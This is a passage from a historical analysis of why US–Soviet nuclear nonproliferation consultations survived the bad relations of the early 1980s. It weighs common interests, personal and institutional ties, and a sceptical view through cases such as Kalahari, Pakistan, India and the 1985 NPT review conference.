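Nuti thought that strategic parity, not troublesome allies, was the main reason the superpowers came together. Once Soviet missiles could reach the United States, he argued, both governments were vulnerable and had to stabilise Europe, above all by keeping nuclear weapons out of West German hands. Nonproliferation was partly a result of this change. For Moscow, he wrote, "the main concern was Germany all along, not China". Drawing on research by the historian Balazs Szalontai, he quoted a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who said the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany). The same diplomat thought that a bomb in India or Pakistan would cause no serious international tension.

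Nuti is probably right about the 1960s, at least on the Soviet side. But in both his account and the one he was criticising, the two powers ended up wanting the same thing. For the consultations, the origin of that shared interest matters mainly because it affects how long the interest should have lasted. If Moscow had cared only about West Germany, its enthusiasm should have faded after West Germany ratified the NPT in 1975. But Soviet delegates were still bringing detailed proposals to the Americans in February 1981. They may have wanted to make sure West Germany stayed in the treaty, or they may by then have had wider reasons for supporting it.

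Nuti, who has written extensively on Italian nuclear policy, also found mistakes in the evidence. The article listed Italy as an early supporter of the NPT that had needed some diplomatic attention but no American pressure. Nuti called this "plainly wrong". Italy fought the treaty hard enough to surprise Washington and ratified only in 1975, later than every other Western European country except France. Italy is one entry in a larger data set, but the error favours the theory. Collusion is feasible only if few states need pressing, so counting a reluctant state as a willing one makes enforcement look easier than it was.

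Nuti's other example was Romania. Coe and Vaynman had stated that neither superpower tried to interfere with the nuclear status of countries in the other's bloc. Nuti, citing the historian Eliza Gheorghe, replied that the United States had done so by using the prospect of nuclear exports to encourage Romania's independence from Moscow. Offering a country civilian technology falls some way short of helping it build a bomb, but it is close to the kind of advantage-seeking that collusion was supposed to prevent, and it suggests that the two powers watched each other's exports for good reason.

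In a footnote, Nuti questioned the model's assumption that only the superpowers could stop a determined state from getting the bomb. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. The 1981 raid set off the campaign against Israel at the IAEA that had worried Haig, so a third country's attempt to enforce nonproliferation gave the superpowers another subject to discuss.

His most damaging objection is about priorities. Both superpowers' nonproliferation policies, he wrote, "seem to be a luxury", pursued only when nothing more urgent was at stake. He had in mind cases such as Pakistan and India, where each power went easy on a country it needed. If he is right, the common interest was often weak. A weak interest would still give the two sides something to talk about, but it would do little to protect the talks in a serious crisis.

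The other reviewers were friendlier. Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian of the IAEA, asked how the theory could explain earlier superpower cooperation, such as the creation of the agency between 1953 and 1957 and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Her question has some force, because the two governments were building the agency before France or China had tested a nuclear weapon, so fear of disobedient allies cannot have been the motive then unless they foresaw the disobedience. Macdonald found the model persuasive but pointed out that it assumed a world with two superpowers. She wondered whether the United States would keep enforcing nonproliferation alone, and whether a rising power such as China would want to collude with it as the Soviet Union had.

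The forum carried no reply from Coe and Vaynman, but they could probably have answered some of the criticism. Their main aim was to explain how the regime could work, so they could accept parity and the German question as additional reasons for wanting it without weakening their argument much. They could also correct the entry for Italy and check whether the pattern still held. Nuti's point about priorities is harder to accommodate. A model in which enforcement requires sacrifices already allows for governments that sometimes find them too great, but if governments do so in the most important cases, the theory explains less than it seems to.

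### The silk thread

Models and data show what governments had reason to want. Writers on the subject often cite a remark by Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister from 1957 to 1985, as evidence of what Soviet leaders said they wanted. He is supposed to have called nonproliferation the one "silk thread" left between the two powers. If he had written this in an instruction to his embassy in 1984, it would be about the best evidence of motive one could expect to find.

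The remark comes from a 2002 book by Vladimir Orlov, Roland Timerbaev and Anton Khlopkov, published thirteen years after Gromyko died. Timerbaev had worked on nonproliferation in Gromyko's ministry for many years and may have heard the remark from Gromyko himself or from a colleague. Either way, the wording depends on at least one person's memory and on a translation. The remark also fits the book's subject, US–Russian cooperation. Until someone finds the phrase in a Soviet document of the period, it is safer to take it as a sign of how Soviet nonproliferation diplomats liked to see their work than as a record of Gromyko's thinking.

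The description was also not literally true for most of the period. It would fit best from November 1983 to March 1985, when the arms talks were suspended.

Gromyko dealt with nonproliferation himself. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *The Issue of Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966) is a secret Soviet summary of his conversations with American officials during that autumn's session of the UN General Assembly. At a lunch on 20 September, Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, told him that nonproliferation was one of the problems they needed to discuss at their coming meetings. American aircraft were then bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The two governments were able to keep nonproliferation separate from the war sixteen years before the consultations began, and at a higher level.

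### The Kalahari test site

The Soviet government's actions in August 1977 are better evidence than what its foreign minister may have said. On 6 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington delivered a message from Brezhnev to President Carter. Soviet intelligence had found signs that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and the Soviet government wanted American help in stopping it. American analysts had not noticed the site, but when they looked, they agreed that it seemed to be for a nuclear test. The United States, Britain, France and West Germany pressed the South African government. On 23 August Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to test, and no test took place at the site.

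South Africa had not joined the NPT and was on poor terms with Moscow, which had no embassy there and almost no means of influencing it. Western governments had far more influence, so they put pressure on South Africa using information from the Soviet Union. This joint enforcement worked faster than either side could have managed alone. It also meant that Moscow showed its main rival some of what Soviet satellites could see, which governments are reluctant to do. South African officials later said that the country had planned to test the device without its uranium core because it did not yet have enough highly enriched uranium, but neither superpower knew this at the time.

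The case is limited evidence for the common-interest view because Moscow had other reasons to make trouble for Pretoria. South African troops had fought Soviet-backed forces in Angola less than two years earlier. Within days, Moscow also made the matter public through the Soviet news agency TASS, which accused South Africa and embarrassed the Western countries that had traded with it. Moscow gave up little by trying to stop an enemy's bomb, and it had been less strict with its own customer in the heavy water sale to India the year before.

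Relations were also far better in 1977 than in 1983. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (1977) is the Soviet account of a meeting in Washington on 23 September, less than seven weeks after the warning. Since leaders were still talking, the Kalahari case is better evidence of a common interest than of cooperation insulated from bad relations. The warning went through the embassy, years before the ambassadorial consultations began, so the two powers could act together in an emergency without a standing channel.

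The two powers found it harder to agree on South Asia because they had different partners there. Topychkanov (2025), in *Interaction on Nuclear Nonproliferation in South Asia*, nevertheless describes a "permanent channel" through which Moscow and Washington exchanged views on the Indian and Pakistani nuclear programmes, even during crises in their own relations. He finds both successes and failures in that dialogue. A channel may be able to survive on exchanges of views alone, without joint enforcement.

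### When a government would walk out

A common interest gives both sides a reason to stay in the talks, but it has to outweigh their reasons to leave. The following example illustrates this comparison with invented numbers. It was created for this reference and is not part of the collusion theory.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to suspend a series of talks in protest at something the other side has done. Let v(own) be what the talks are worth to it and v(other) what they are worth to its rival. Let g be the value of the gesture, such as the approval it would win at home or among allies. Finally, let λ (lambda) be the weight that the government puts on hurting its rival. If λ is 0, it doesn't care what the rival loses. If λ is 1, it values each unit of the rival's loss as much as a unit of its own gain. The government suspends the talks if

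g + λ·v(other) > v(own).

The left side is what it gains by walking out, and the right side is what it gives up. A gesture would therefore tempt it to walk out only if g exceeds v(own) − λ·v(other).

If the talks are worth 10 to each side and λ is 0.5, a government that walks out loses 10 and counts its rival's loss of 10 as a gain of 5. It therefore suspends the talks only if the value of the gesture, g, is more than 5. If the talks are worth only 2 to this government but still 10 to its rival, it loses 2 by walking out and still counts the rival's loss as a gain of 5. It then suspends the talks for any g above −3, so it will walk out even if the gesture itself does it some harm, for example because its allies complain.

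The table adds three variations. A channel closes if either side leaves, so the lower of the two thresholds is the one to watch.

| Worth to A | Worth to B | λ | A leaves if g exceeds | B leaves if g exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.5 | −3 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

A channel is safer when both sides need it equally. The talks in the third row are worth 12 in total, the same as in the second row, but the two sides share that value equally, and neither leaves unless the gesture is worth more than 3. The lower total, 12 instead of 20, therefore can't be the only reason the talks in the second row are fragile. B's strong attachment to those talks makes them more fragile, because A can hurt B by leaving.

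The fourth row shows that an unequal interest in the talks endangers them most when the governments are enemies. If A had no wish to hurt B, it would stay unless the gesture was worth more than 2. The last row shows that common interest alone can't be relied on to protect the talks. As λ approaches 1, even two governments that value the talks highly and equally will give them up for a small gesture, because for each, the other's loss almost makes up for its own.

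In bad years, a leader has more to gain from a show of anger (g) and a stronger desire to do harm (λ). If common interest kept the consultations going through 1983 and 1984, both governments must have valued them highly. The collusion theory gives a reason to think they did, since both powers had clients to restrain and exports to protect from undercutting. But Moscow was the more eager side in 1981, which suggests that it needed the talks more and that Washington was therefore more likely to use them as a weapon. Washington seems not to have done so after December 1982. Either American officials had come to value the talks more (a larger v), or they had little to gain (a small g) from cancelling a meeting about centrifuge parts and inspection rules that few voters had heard of. We can't tell which from the dates of the meetings.

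The formula leaves out several possibilities. A government may worry about its reputation for keeping appointments, or suspend talks for a month and then return. It may also misjudge how much its rival values the talks, and a delegation that needs them badly has a reason to hide that.

Common interests can also change, and better relations do not necessarily preserve them. Einhorn and Samore (2002), in *Heading Off Iran's Bomb*, wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union had had "an effective partnership" against proliferation, and called for renewed cooperation with Russia over Iran. Relations were much warmer by then than in 1984. But in 1995 Russia, whose nuclear industry badly needed the money, had signed a contract to complete Iran's reactor at Bushehr. Moscow therefore also had a commercial interest in a project that Washington saw mainly as a proliferation risk. The divergence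 has since widened. In January 2026 the Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy research organisation, described Russia and China as spoilers of the nonproliferation sanctions that they had once supported.

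## The view that people and institutions kept the talks alive

Both governments stood to gain from the consultations, but someone still had to arrange them. According to *End of an Era* (Bidgood and Potter, 2021), an "objective convergence of interests" does not guarantee cooperation, and both governments have to make "deliberate and persistent efforts" to achieve it. The paper therefore examines the officials who did this work and the agencies that employed them.

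Bidgood and Potter argue, roughly, that officials who meet often learn what the other government fears and wants, so they notice where the two could agree. These officials come to trust each other enough to try out ideas that neither government has approved. Agencies with staff who work on nonproliferation full time will defend it when other departments would trade it away. Each negotiation also leaves behind people who know whom to call about the next one, which is why Bidgood and Potter hold that nonproliferation cooperation leads to more of it. One could add, in support of their view, that once officials have set a date for the next meeting, a minister who wants to punish the other side has to cancel it, which is a more deliberate step than never arranging it.

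The War on the Rocks article says that officials also needed "high-level buy-in" to turn agreement in principle into policy. That is sensible, but it makes the article's explanation harder to test. If leaders wanted the talks anyway, the friendships and agencies may have made little difference.

### A hike above Lake Geneva

The main example of personal trust given for this view is the friendship between Roland Timerbaev, of the Soviet Foreign Ministry, and George Bunn, an American lawyer. Bunn had drafted the law that created the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) and became its first general counsel. In the mid-1960s the two men handled the day-to-day negotiation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), though neither headed his delegation.

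By 1967 the negotiators were stuck on who should inspect nuclear plants in Western Europe. The Europeans, with American support, wanted to leave the job to Euratom, their own regional agency. Moscow would not accept West Germany and other NATO allies inspecting one another. In his 2013 tribute to Bunn, the Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam*, Timerbaev recalled that he and a colleague, Vladimir Shustov, went hiking in the summer of 1967 with Bunn and another American, Culver Gleysteen. He and Shustov, he wrote, suggested that Euratom could negotiate a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, provided the IAEA kept overall responsibility for verification. The four men wrote down the idea in the cable car on the way back.

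George Bunn and Gleysteen had instructions not to compromise on verification. The Soviet negotiators had the same instructions, according to *Roland Timerbaev (1927–2019), At the Vanguard of Nuclear Nonproliferation* by George's son, Matthew Bunn (2019). In Physics Today's *Obituary of George Bunn*, Matthew called the negotiators' compromise an "act of disobedience".

In *Transcript of Interview with Roland Timerbaev* (Hooper and Rissanen, 2007), Timerbaev explained how such things were possible. The deputies discussed wording *ad referendum*, so nothing bound either government until it approved the text. Sometimes they presented an agreed formula to Washington as a Soviet proposal and to Moscow as an American one. This occasionally caused trouble when Gromyko met the US secretary of state and they disagreed about whose formula it was. The practice required trust, because either side could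 have embarrassed the other by revealing where an idea came from.

The word "disobedience" makes the hike sound more decisive than it was. The governments could still have rejected the compromise, and the negotiators did not finish the safeguards article until about January 1968, after long American efforts to persuade West Germany. Timerbaev is the best witness for the importance of personal trust, but in the same interview he gave much of the credit to a presidential decision and a common interest. He said that serious negotiation on the treaty had begun in 1966, after President Lyndon Johnson's White House gave up its plan for a nuclear force shared among NATO allies, and he thought that fear of West Germany was the main reason Moscow came to favour strict safeguards.

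The friendship also dates from the NPT negotiations of the 1960s, well before the talks of the early 1980s. Bunn left government after those negotiations and became dean of a law school in Wisconsin. He returned to arms control in the 1980s as a teacher, first at the Naval War College and later at Stanford. He and Timerbaev may have set an example for later negotiators, but Bunn held no government post from which he could have kept the consultations going.

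### Careers and posts in the 1980s

Timerbaev did hold such a post. A catalogue entry at Digital Commonwealth, an online library, puts him in a senior position at the Foreign Ministry from 1964 to 1985, which covers at least most of the first five rounds. He had worked for Gromyko on nuclear matters since the 1950s. In early 1975 he and a British ambassador, John Thomson, spent a night over dinner and whiskey negotiating the documents that launched the London suppliers' group. Few American officials could match that experience. It is unclear how much he had to do with the consultations themselves, and Petrosyants, from the state committee for atomic energy, led the Soviet delegation in Helsinki.

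American officials changed jobs more often. Lewis Dunn, interviewed in CSIS's *The Negotiator Files*, was a special assistant on nonproliferation at the State Department, an assistant director of ACDA and ambassador to the 1985 NPT review conference, all in the Reagan administration. In 1987 he began a long career at a private company. He worked on nonproliferation in the same years as Kennedy, and his moves connected the State Department and ACDA, the two agencies most concerned with it.

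The 1985 conference is the best evidence that this sort of work had results. Timerbaev worked closely with American officials there, and Kennedy and Petrosyants had met that April partly to prepare for it. It ended in consensus, unlike the conference five years earlier. The CIA's secret assessment *The 1985 NPT Review Conference* (July 1986) judged that US–Soviet cooperation had "contributed significantly" to that outcome. It also credited a relative lack of tension between rich and poor countries. The analysts worked for one of the two governments, but they had not conducted the negotiations and had less reason than Dunn or Timerbaev to praise them. Their judgment is good evidence that cooperation helped the conference, but it does not show whether the two delegations cooperated because they knew each other or because their governments had told them to.

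Officials' long experience helps less when government policy is against cooperation. In 1985 Sergey Kislyak was a second secretary writing in favour of stronger safeguards, and by 2008 he was Russia's ambassador in Washington. In his PIR Center essay that year, Potter believed that he and Kislyak still agreed on the need to avoid nuclear catastrophe. But he also reported that cooperation had in some respects gone backwards since the Cold War and that the two governments no longer held regular consultations. Having an ambassador in Washington who knew the subject well had not been enough to restore those consultations.

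Timerbaev had a similar experience in 1995, when the members of the NPT met to decide how long to extend it. He had helped write the treaty, and most of the delegates at the conference knew him, but he had retired from government and was teaching in California. "I was a nobody," he recalled in *Oral History Interview with Roland Timerbaev* (Onderco, 2016). He told the Russian delegation that he wanted the treaty renewed for 25 years at a time, to keep up the pressure for disarmament. The delegation preferred to extend it indefinitely, as Washington wanted.

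### The agencies

Potter and Bidgood single out the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) as a strong institutional advocate for nonproliferation. They think such advocates help explain why Washington was willing to confront South Africa over the Kalahari test site in 1977, even though doing so damaged relations with a country whose forces it was siding with in Angola. An official responsible for southern Africa might well have preferred to keep quiet, but ACDA was a separate agency whose staff had the job of arguing for nonproliferation.

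However, ACDA was also responsible for arms control, and the Geneva talks still broke down in 1983, so having an agency to advocate for a subject was not enough to protect talks on it. Kennedy, who led the nonproliferation consultations, also worked for the secretary of state rather than for ACDA.

The Soviet state committee for atomic energy fits the explanation less well, because Soviet atomic officials had not always welcomed inspectors. Timerbaev told Hooper and Rissanen that in the IAEA's early years these officials wanted the Board of Governors to stop drafting detailed safeguards procedures. The Foreign Ministry was more sympathetic to safeguards, and Gromyko overruled the atomic officials. When Petrosyants went to Helsinki almost three decades later, he was probably carrying out a policy that diplomats had fought for against the atomic officials. His presence was still useful, because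 nuclear officials could obstruct export controls more easily if nobody had consulted them.

Aleksandr Kolbin, who wrote the chapter on Soviet leaders' attitudes in Orlov and Semenov's book, finds that nonproliferation had become a field with its own experts and institutions in the United States but was a much less important idea in Soviet foreign policy. He says Moscow's approach depended on the state of strategic relations and on whether it could cooperate as an equal. If Kolbin is right, organised support for the talks was stronger in Washington. Yet Moscow was more eager for them in 1981, which suggests that a government can strongly want talks without having many specialists to press for them.

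### Vienna and the habit of meeting

IAEA meetings regularly brought US and Soviet officials to the same city. Timerbaev dated active US–Soviet cooperation on the agency's Board from about 1963. In 1974 the State Department noted that the two countries' missions in Vienna consulted often and had an "excellent record of cooperation and mutual support". Because the Board met on its own timetable, neither government had to invite the other or explain to its public why it was receiving a delegation, which mattered most when relations were bad. The Soviet delegates made their February 1981 proposals alongside a Board meeting, and the third formal round also took place in Vienna.

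The Board kept meeting through 1981 and 1982, when the bilateral contacts became irregular. Soviet delegates could hand over their proposals there, but they could not make Washington answer them. At least one round of the formal talks took place in Moscow and another in Helsinki, so the two governments did not depend on the Board's timetable once they had decided to meet.

Technical work, such as Shultz had planned for his working groups, gave the delegates something to do when they met. In the late 1970s, for example, American and Soviet experts spent two years drafting a ban on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They continued even after news that the United States planned to deploy a neutron bomb, which is designed to kill mainly by radiation. They produced a joint text and defended it together against other countries' criticisms. Potter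 and Bidgood believe that this contact made it easier for the two sides to work together on a nuclear test ban and on chemical weapons. But the draft never became a treaty, and it disappeared from the negotiating agenda in the 1990s.

### The Big Five

Kolbin also offers seemingly direct evidence against the importance of individuals. From the early 1970s, representatives of five bodies coordinated Soviet policy: the Politburo, the KGB, the Military-Industrial Commission, the Foreign Ministry and the Defence Ministry. Participants called the group the "Big Five". Kolbin concludes that because of this system, personal influence on Soviet cooperation with the United States was "quite weak" between 1970 and 1985.

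Kolbin's conclusion weakens Potter and Bidgood's explanation less than it seems to. He borrows his categories from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who used the personal level to discuss the nature of statesmen and leaders, so Kolbin is mainly saying that it made little difference whether Brezhnev or Andropov was in charge. A middle-ranking diplomat such as Timerbaev could still have mattered. Kolbin's conclusion even supports the institutional half of the explanation, since a committee of five agencies could keep policy steady while three Soviet leaders died in less than two and a half years.

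But the Big Five also handled arms control. The same system kept Soviet delegations at the nonproliferation talks and withdrew them from the arms control talks in Geneva, so it cannot explain why the two sets of talks fared differently.

The system weakened under Gorbachev. In 1985 Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member who coordinated arms control, told Marshal Sergei Akhromeev that he and a senior diplomat would no longer write disarmament policy and that the political leadership would now do it. Nazarkin (2021), who negotiated on the Soviet side, credits the leaders' summits of 1985 to 1988 with putting the US–Soviet dialogue back on track, which experienced negotiators had not managed to do, at least in arms control.

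### What the witnesses leave out

Much of the evidence for personal trust comes from the people involved or their friends and relatives. Timerbaev wrote Bunn's obituary, and Bunn's son wrote Timerbaev's. In the last days of the Soviet Union, Potter and Timerbaev set out to train young specialists together. *In Remembrance of Ambassador Roland Timerbaev*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which Potter directs, describes hours of conversation in which Timerbaev and Bunn hardly seemed to represent different countries. There is no reason to doubt the friendship, and both men described the hike in print. But people who have spent their careers negotiating are likely to think that negotiators matter, and obituaries are unlikely to describe the meetings that went badly.

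*End of an Era* examines seven cases of successful US–Russian cooperation after the Cold War, so it cannot show whether good personal relations were just as common in the failures. Timerbaev's contacts and experience extended beyond nonproliferation. Khlopkov, in *Roland Timerbaev*, lists four arms control agreements of the 1970s that Timerbaev helped to negotiate, including the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Yet only the nonproliferation talks carried on through 1984. Potter and Bidgood could reply that trust helps only when governments are already close to agreement. That is plausible, but then trust alone cannot explain which talks survived.

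### Who restarted the talks in 1982

Officials did much of the preparation, including the Soviet proposals and Hartman's plan for a meeting, and Shultz's cable reads largely as an answer to his ambassador. The State Department customarily sends cables in the secretary's name whether or not he has read them, so Haig's and Shultz's names on the cables do not prove that either man took much personal interest.

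But Timerbaev, ACDA, the Soviet state committee and the Board had all been in place during the lapse, so they cannot explain why formal talks began in December 1982 and not a year earlier. The change came from two political decisions by the new administration, which had settled its policy and chosen Kennedy. Most likely, officials on both sides had kept the proposals ready, and the talks began when people above them in Washington gave permission.

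Officials probably played a larger part once the series was running, because Kennedy had a post with a clear mandate and the two governments had agreed to meet regularly. The arrangement also seems to have outlasted some of the people involved. Timerbaev had moved to New York by about 1986 and Dunn left government in 1987, but Potter says that the consultations continued until the late 1980s. This suggests that the talks depended more on posts and routines than on friendships. Records of how Washington and Moscow set the dates in 1984 would settle much of the question of who kept the talks alive. Potter and Bidgood's case would be strong if Kennedy's office arranged the Vienna round with its Soviet counterparts and only informed the White House. It would be weaker if Reagan or Shultz had to approve each meeting, since the officials would then have been maintaining talks that their superiors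 had already chosen to protect.

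## The view that the talks survived because they asked little

Reagan and Shultz may have let the consultations continue because nobody had much reason to stop them. On this sceptical view, the talks bound neither government, attracted little attention, and came second whenever nonproliferation conflicted with a stronger interest. Cancelling them would have been a weak gesture (a small g in the suspension condition), but talks of this kind would not have changed much either.

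Among the historians, Nuti comes closest to this view. In Maddux and Macdonald's forum, he objects that both powers treated nonproliferation as a luxury.

Judging the sceptics' view requires knowing what the two governments asked of each other. Poor results alone would not prove it, because governments can make large demands, refuse them all and still keep meeting. The best evidence on the American side is Haig's cable of December 1981, in the Reagan Library folder, although he sent it a year before the formal series began. Haig told Hartman that American and Soviet interests diverged over Libya, India and Cuba, but he left India off the list of points to raise with Gromyko. Pakistan and Israel were on the list only in case Gromyko brought them up.

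Haig promised guidance on other issues, so he may have added India later. But the preview of the Moscow round in Press three years later did not mention India or Pakistan either. Potter and Bidgood, who have worked through much of the declassified record, describe the talks more broadly. They write in War on the Rocks that the two governments met regularly to review "all issues of nonproliferation concern to either party".

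### Pakistan and the Afghan war

The United States wanted to supply the Afghan resistance from Pakistan, and it also wanted Pakistan to give up its nuclear weapons programme. The Soviet Union opposed both the programme and the supplies. In April 1979 Carter cut off most aid to Pakistan under the Symington amendment, which barred aid to countries that imported uranium enrichment equipment without putting all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, his defence secretary, Harold Brown, said the United States still objected to the programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

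Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, dismissed Carter's offer of $400 million as too small. In 1981 the Reagan administration agreed to provide $3.2 billion over six years, about half of it military, and to sell Pakistan 40 F-16 fighters. That December, the month of Haig's cable, Congress allowed the president to waive the Symington amendment for Pakistan for six years. Aid would still stop if Pakistan exploded a nuclear device.

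Congress added another condition in 1985, the Pressler amendment, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush kept certifying this until 1989, despite growing evidence of Pakistan's progress. Bush declined to do so in October 1990, and most of the aid stopped. By then Soviet troops had been out of Afghanistan for more than a year, and Washington needed Pakistan less.

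If Gromyko raised Pakistan, Hartman was to answer that Washington was still trying to extend safeguards to every facility there and was supplying no nuclear items. Both statements were true, but they left out the main change in American policy. Washington was about to lift its penalty on Pakistan for the nuclear programme.

In an article the forum also reviewed, Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller rejected the idea that Washington sacrificed nonproliferation to the war. They found that American officials, after failing to prevent a Pakistani weapons capability, tried to persuade Pakistan to keep it hidden and not to test it. Pakistan did not test until 1998. Macdonald accepted that the United States had gone further than scholars often thought, but she still suspected that it would have imposed heavier sanctions on a country it needed less.

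Nothing connects this American pressure with the consultations. Washington had its own laws and fears about a Pakistani test, and would presumably have acted on them without hearing from Moscow. The Soviets had some reason to avoid nonproliferation talks with a government that was arming Pakistan, but they attended anyway. Their attendance fits the sceptics' view if Soviet delegates never pressed Washington on Pakistan, but if they did and accepted a refusal, the talks were sturdier than the sceptics suppose.

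### India

On India, the positions were reversed. Moscow was India's main arms supplier and did not want to lose its friendship, while Washington wanted Moscow to use its influence against an Indian bomb. Haig complained to Hartman that the Soviets had not been "forthcoming" about this.

It is unclear how hard Moscow had tried in the past. Topychkanov cites Hungarian diplomatic sources who reported that the Soviet Union knew in advance about India's 1974 explosion and "applied strong pressure" to prevent it. An American assessment at the time found no sign that Moscow had known, but reported that the Soviets had lobbied India hard, without success, to join the NPT. The CIA's *The 1985 Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference* (1985) judged that Moscow had acquiesced in the test to avoid straining its ties with India. These accounts are compatible with Moscow publicly describing the explosion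 as peaceful and never condemning it.

At the United Nations, each power sided with its partner. After 1977 the United States voted for every Pakistani resolution proposing a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia, which India opposed, and the Soviet Union abstained on them until it broke up. In private, however, Soviet diplomats were worried. According to a Hungarian telegram that Topychkanov cites, one of them told colleagues from other Warsaw Pact embassies in 1987 that it was "nearly inevitable" that India would cross the nuclear threshold. He expected the nonproliferation system to collapse as a result, and other countries to accuse Moscow of helping India.

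The following year Moscow agreed to sell India two large power reactors with safeguards on the plant but not on India's other nuclear facilities, even though it had declared its support for full-scope safeguards in 1978. Washington had also found a way around its own rules. A 1978 law required countries importing American reactor fuel to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, which India refused. In 1982 the Reagan administration arranged for France to supply the fuel for India's Tarapur power station instead.

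Moscow insisted on strict safeguards for the goods it sold, which made it harder for India to use them in weapons. But the policy dated from the 1970s, so the consultations did not create it, and there is no sign that they made it stricter. India is the sceptics' best case because Washington knew what it wanted from Moscow and apparently chose not to ask for it.

### Libya's spent fuel

Libya should have been an easier case. It had joined the NPT, but the CIA noted that it had repeatedly said in public that it wanted nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was its main nuclear supplier and had provided a research reactor at Tajura, near Tripoli. The reactor ran on highly enriched uranium, some of which remained in the spent fuel and could be recovered for a weapon. Haig hoped that the Soviet Union would take the spent fuel back instead of letting it accumulate. The United States was already urging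 its own customers to return such fuel.

Haig asked for little. Moscow already took back spent fuel from the power reactors it had built in Eastern Europe, and a research reactor produces far less. The folder with Haig's cable does not contain Moscow's reply. But Libya still had highly enriched spent fuel from Tajura in 2009, when an aircraft took the last of it to Russia under a US-supported programme. If Moscow agreed to Haig's request in the 1980s, Moscow did not fully carry it out.

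Haig also expected Moscow to keep tight restrictions on the rest of its nuclear aid to Libya. Moscow had been cautious about such exports since its experience with China in the 1950s, so any restraint it showed may have had nothing to do with the Americans. In the summer of 1985, the Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Soviets Curbing Spread of A-Arms* cited Potter's finding that the Soviet record was "imperfect". Moscow was still supplying nuclear materials to Libya, Cuba and Argentina.

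### Israel after the Osirak raid

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor under IAEA safeguards. Arab governments wanted the IAEA to punish Israel, and Washington wanted to keep Israel in the agency. Moscow needed the agency to work but also wanted the Arab states' goodwill. According to the CIA, Moscow had in earlier years gained standing among non-nuclear states by publicly disparaging Western efforts to bring Israel and South Africa into the NPT.

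Haig's warning about political quarrels in the IAEA may have been a request for Soviet help, but it did not stop the General Conference from rejecting the Israeli delegation's credentials in 1982. Three years later, the Los Angeles Times reported that Congress had cut $5.7 million, or a quarter, from the administration's request for the IAEA because of the agency's treatment of Israel.

The quarrel then threatened the 1985 NPT review conference. The American delegation had instructions to leave if the conference denied Israel the observer status it gave to other states. The neutral and non-aligned members accepted Israel as an observer, and the conference created a separate category for the Palestine Liberation Organization. Iraq demanded sanctions against Israel, but a small committee advising the conference president refused. On the last day Iraq settled for a statement that expressed "profound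 concern" and recalled a UN resolution on the raid.

The CIA reported that American and Soviet delegates worked well together on that committee, so their cooperation may have helped contain the dispute. But the CIA also credited Egypt with a large part in the deal over observers, and other delegates were tired of hearing about Osirak after years of debate elsewhere.

### Cuba and the Treaty of Tlatelolco

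The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. The United States had just ratified a protocol in which outside powers promise to keep such weapons out of their own territories in the region. Haig wrote that it would be helpful if Moscow could "continue to try to persuade" Cuba to join the treaty. His wording suggests he thought Moscow was already trying, although he told Hartman privately that it could do more.

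Moscow had considerable influence in Cuba, which depended on Soviet aid and had ordered a Soviet nuclear power plant near Cienfuegos. It could have made the reactors conditional on Cuba joining the treaty. Cuba did not sign until 1995, four years after the Soviet Union broke up, and ratified the treaty in 2002. One of its objections was the American naval base at Guantánamo, which Moscow could do nothing about. Potter thought that Moscow was stalling on the power plant, which may have been a form of restraint but was not what Haig had asked for.

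In May 1985 Moscow used a meeting of the organisation that oversees the NPT to criticise American arms control policy, but it also restated its support for the treaty and so kept to the position on nonproliferation that it shared with Washington. It did the same on a larger scale that autumn.

Haig's specific requests about Cuba and Tajura therefore had no visible result while the Soviet Union existed. Washington does not seem to have treated this as very important, which fits the sceptical view. But we cannot learn from Haig's cable what Kennedy asked for once regular meetings had begun.

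### The 1985 review conference

Those who disagree with the sceptics can point to results from the years of the formal talks. Even Fred Iklé, an under secretary of defence and one of the administration's hardliners, told the Los Angeles Times that the superpowers' efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had been "astonishingly successful".

The consultations produced at least one understanding about how the two governments would behave. According to the CIA's August 1985 assessment, Soviet delegates at the 1984 and 1985 meetings agreed to emphasise the NPT's security benefits for all countries, to use the coming conference to strengthen the treaty, and to avoid polemics. The understanding was not legally binding, but it required restraint from Moscow, because many non-nuclear states were angry about the arms race and Soviet diplomats could easily have won their approval by blaming Washington.

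Moscow also set limits. It rejected an American suggestion that the two powers issue a joint statement supporting the treaty just before the conference. On 6 August it began a moratorium on its own nuclear tests, to last until 1 January 1986, and invited Washington to join. The CIA saw this partly as a way to direct criticism at the United States.

The conference met in Geneva from 27 August to 21 September, with 86 member states attending. The following July, the CIA judged that the two delegations had kept their "gentleman's agreement" on restraint, although TASS and *Pravda* broke its spirit with articles attacking the American record. Both delegations admitted that arms control had made little progress, which partly defused the criticism. Both also circulated accounts of their work on civilian nuclear energy, which helped to answer complaints from developing countries. The West German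 ambassador accused Moscow of violating the treaty's disarmament article by leaving the Geneva missile talks in 1983.

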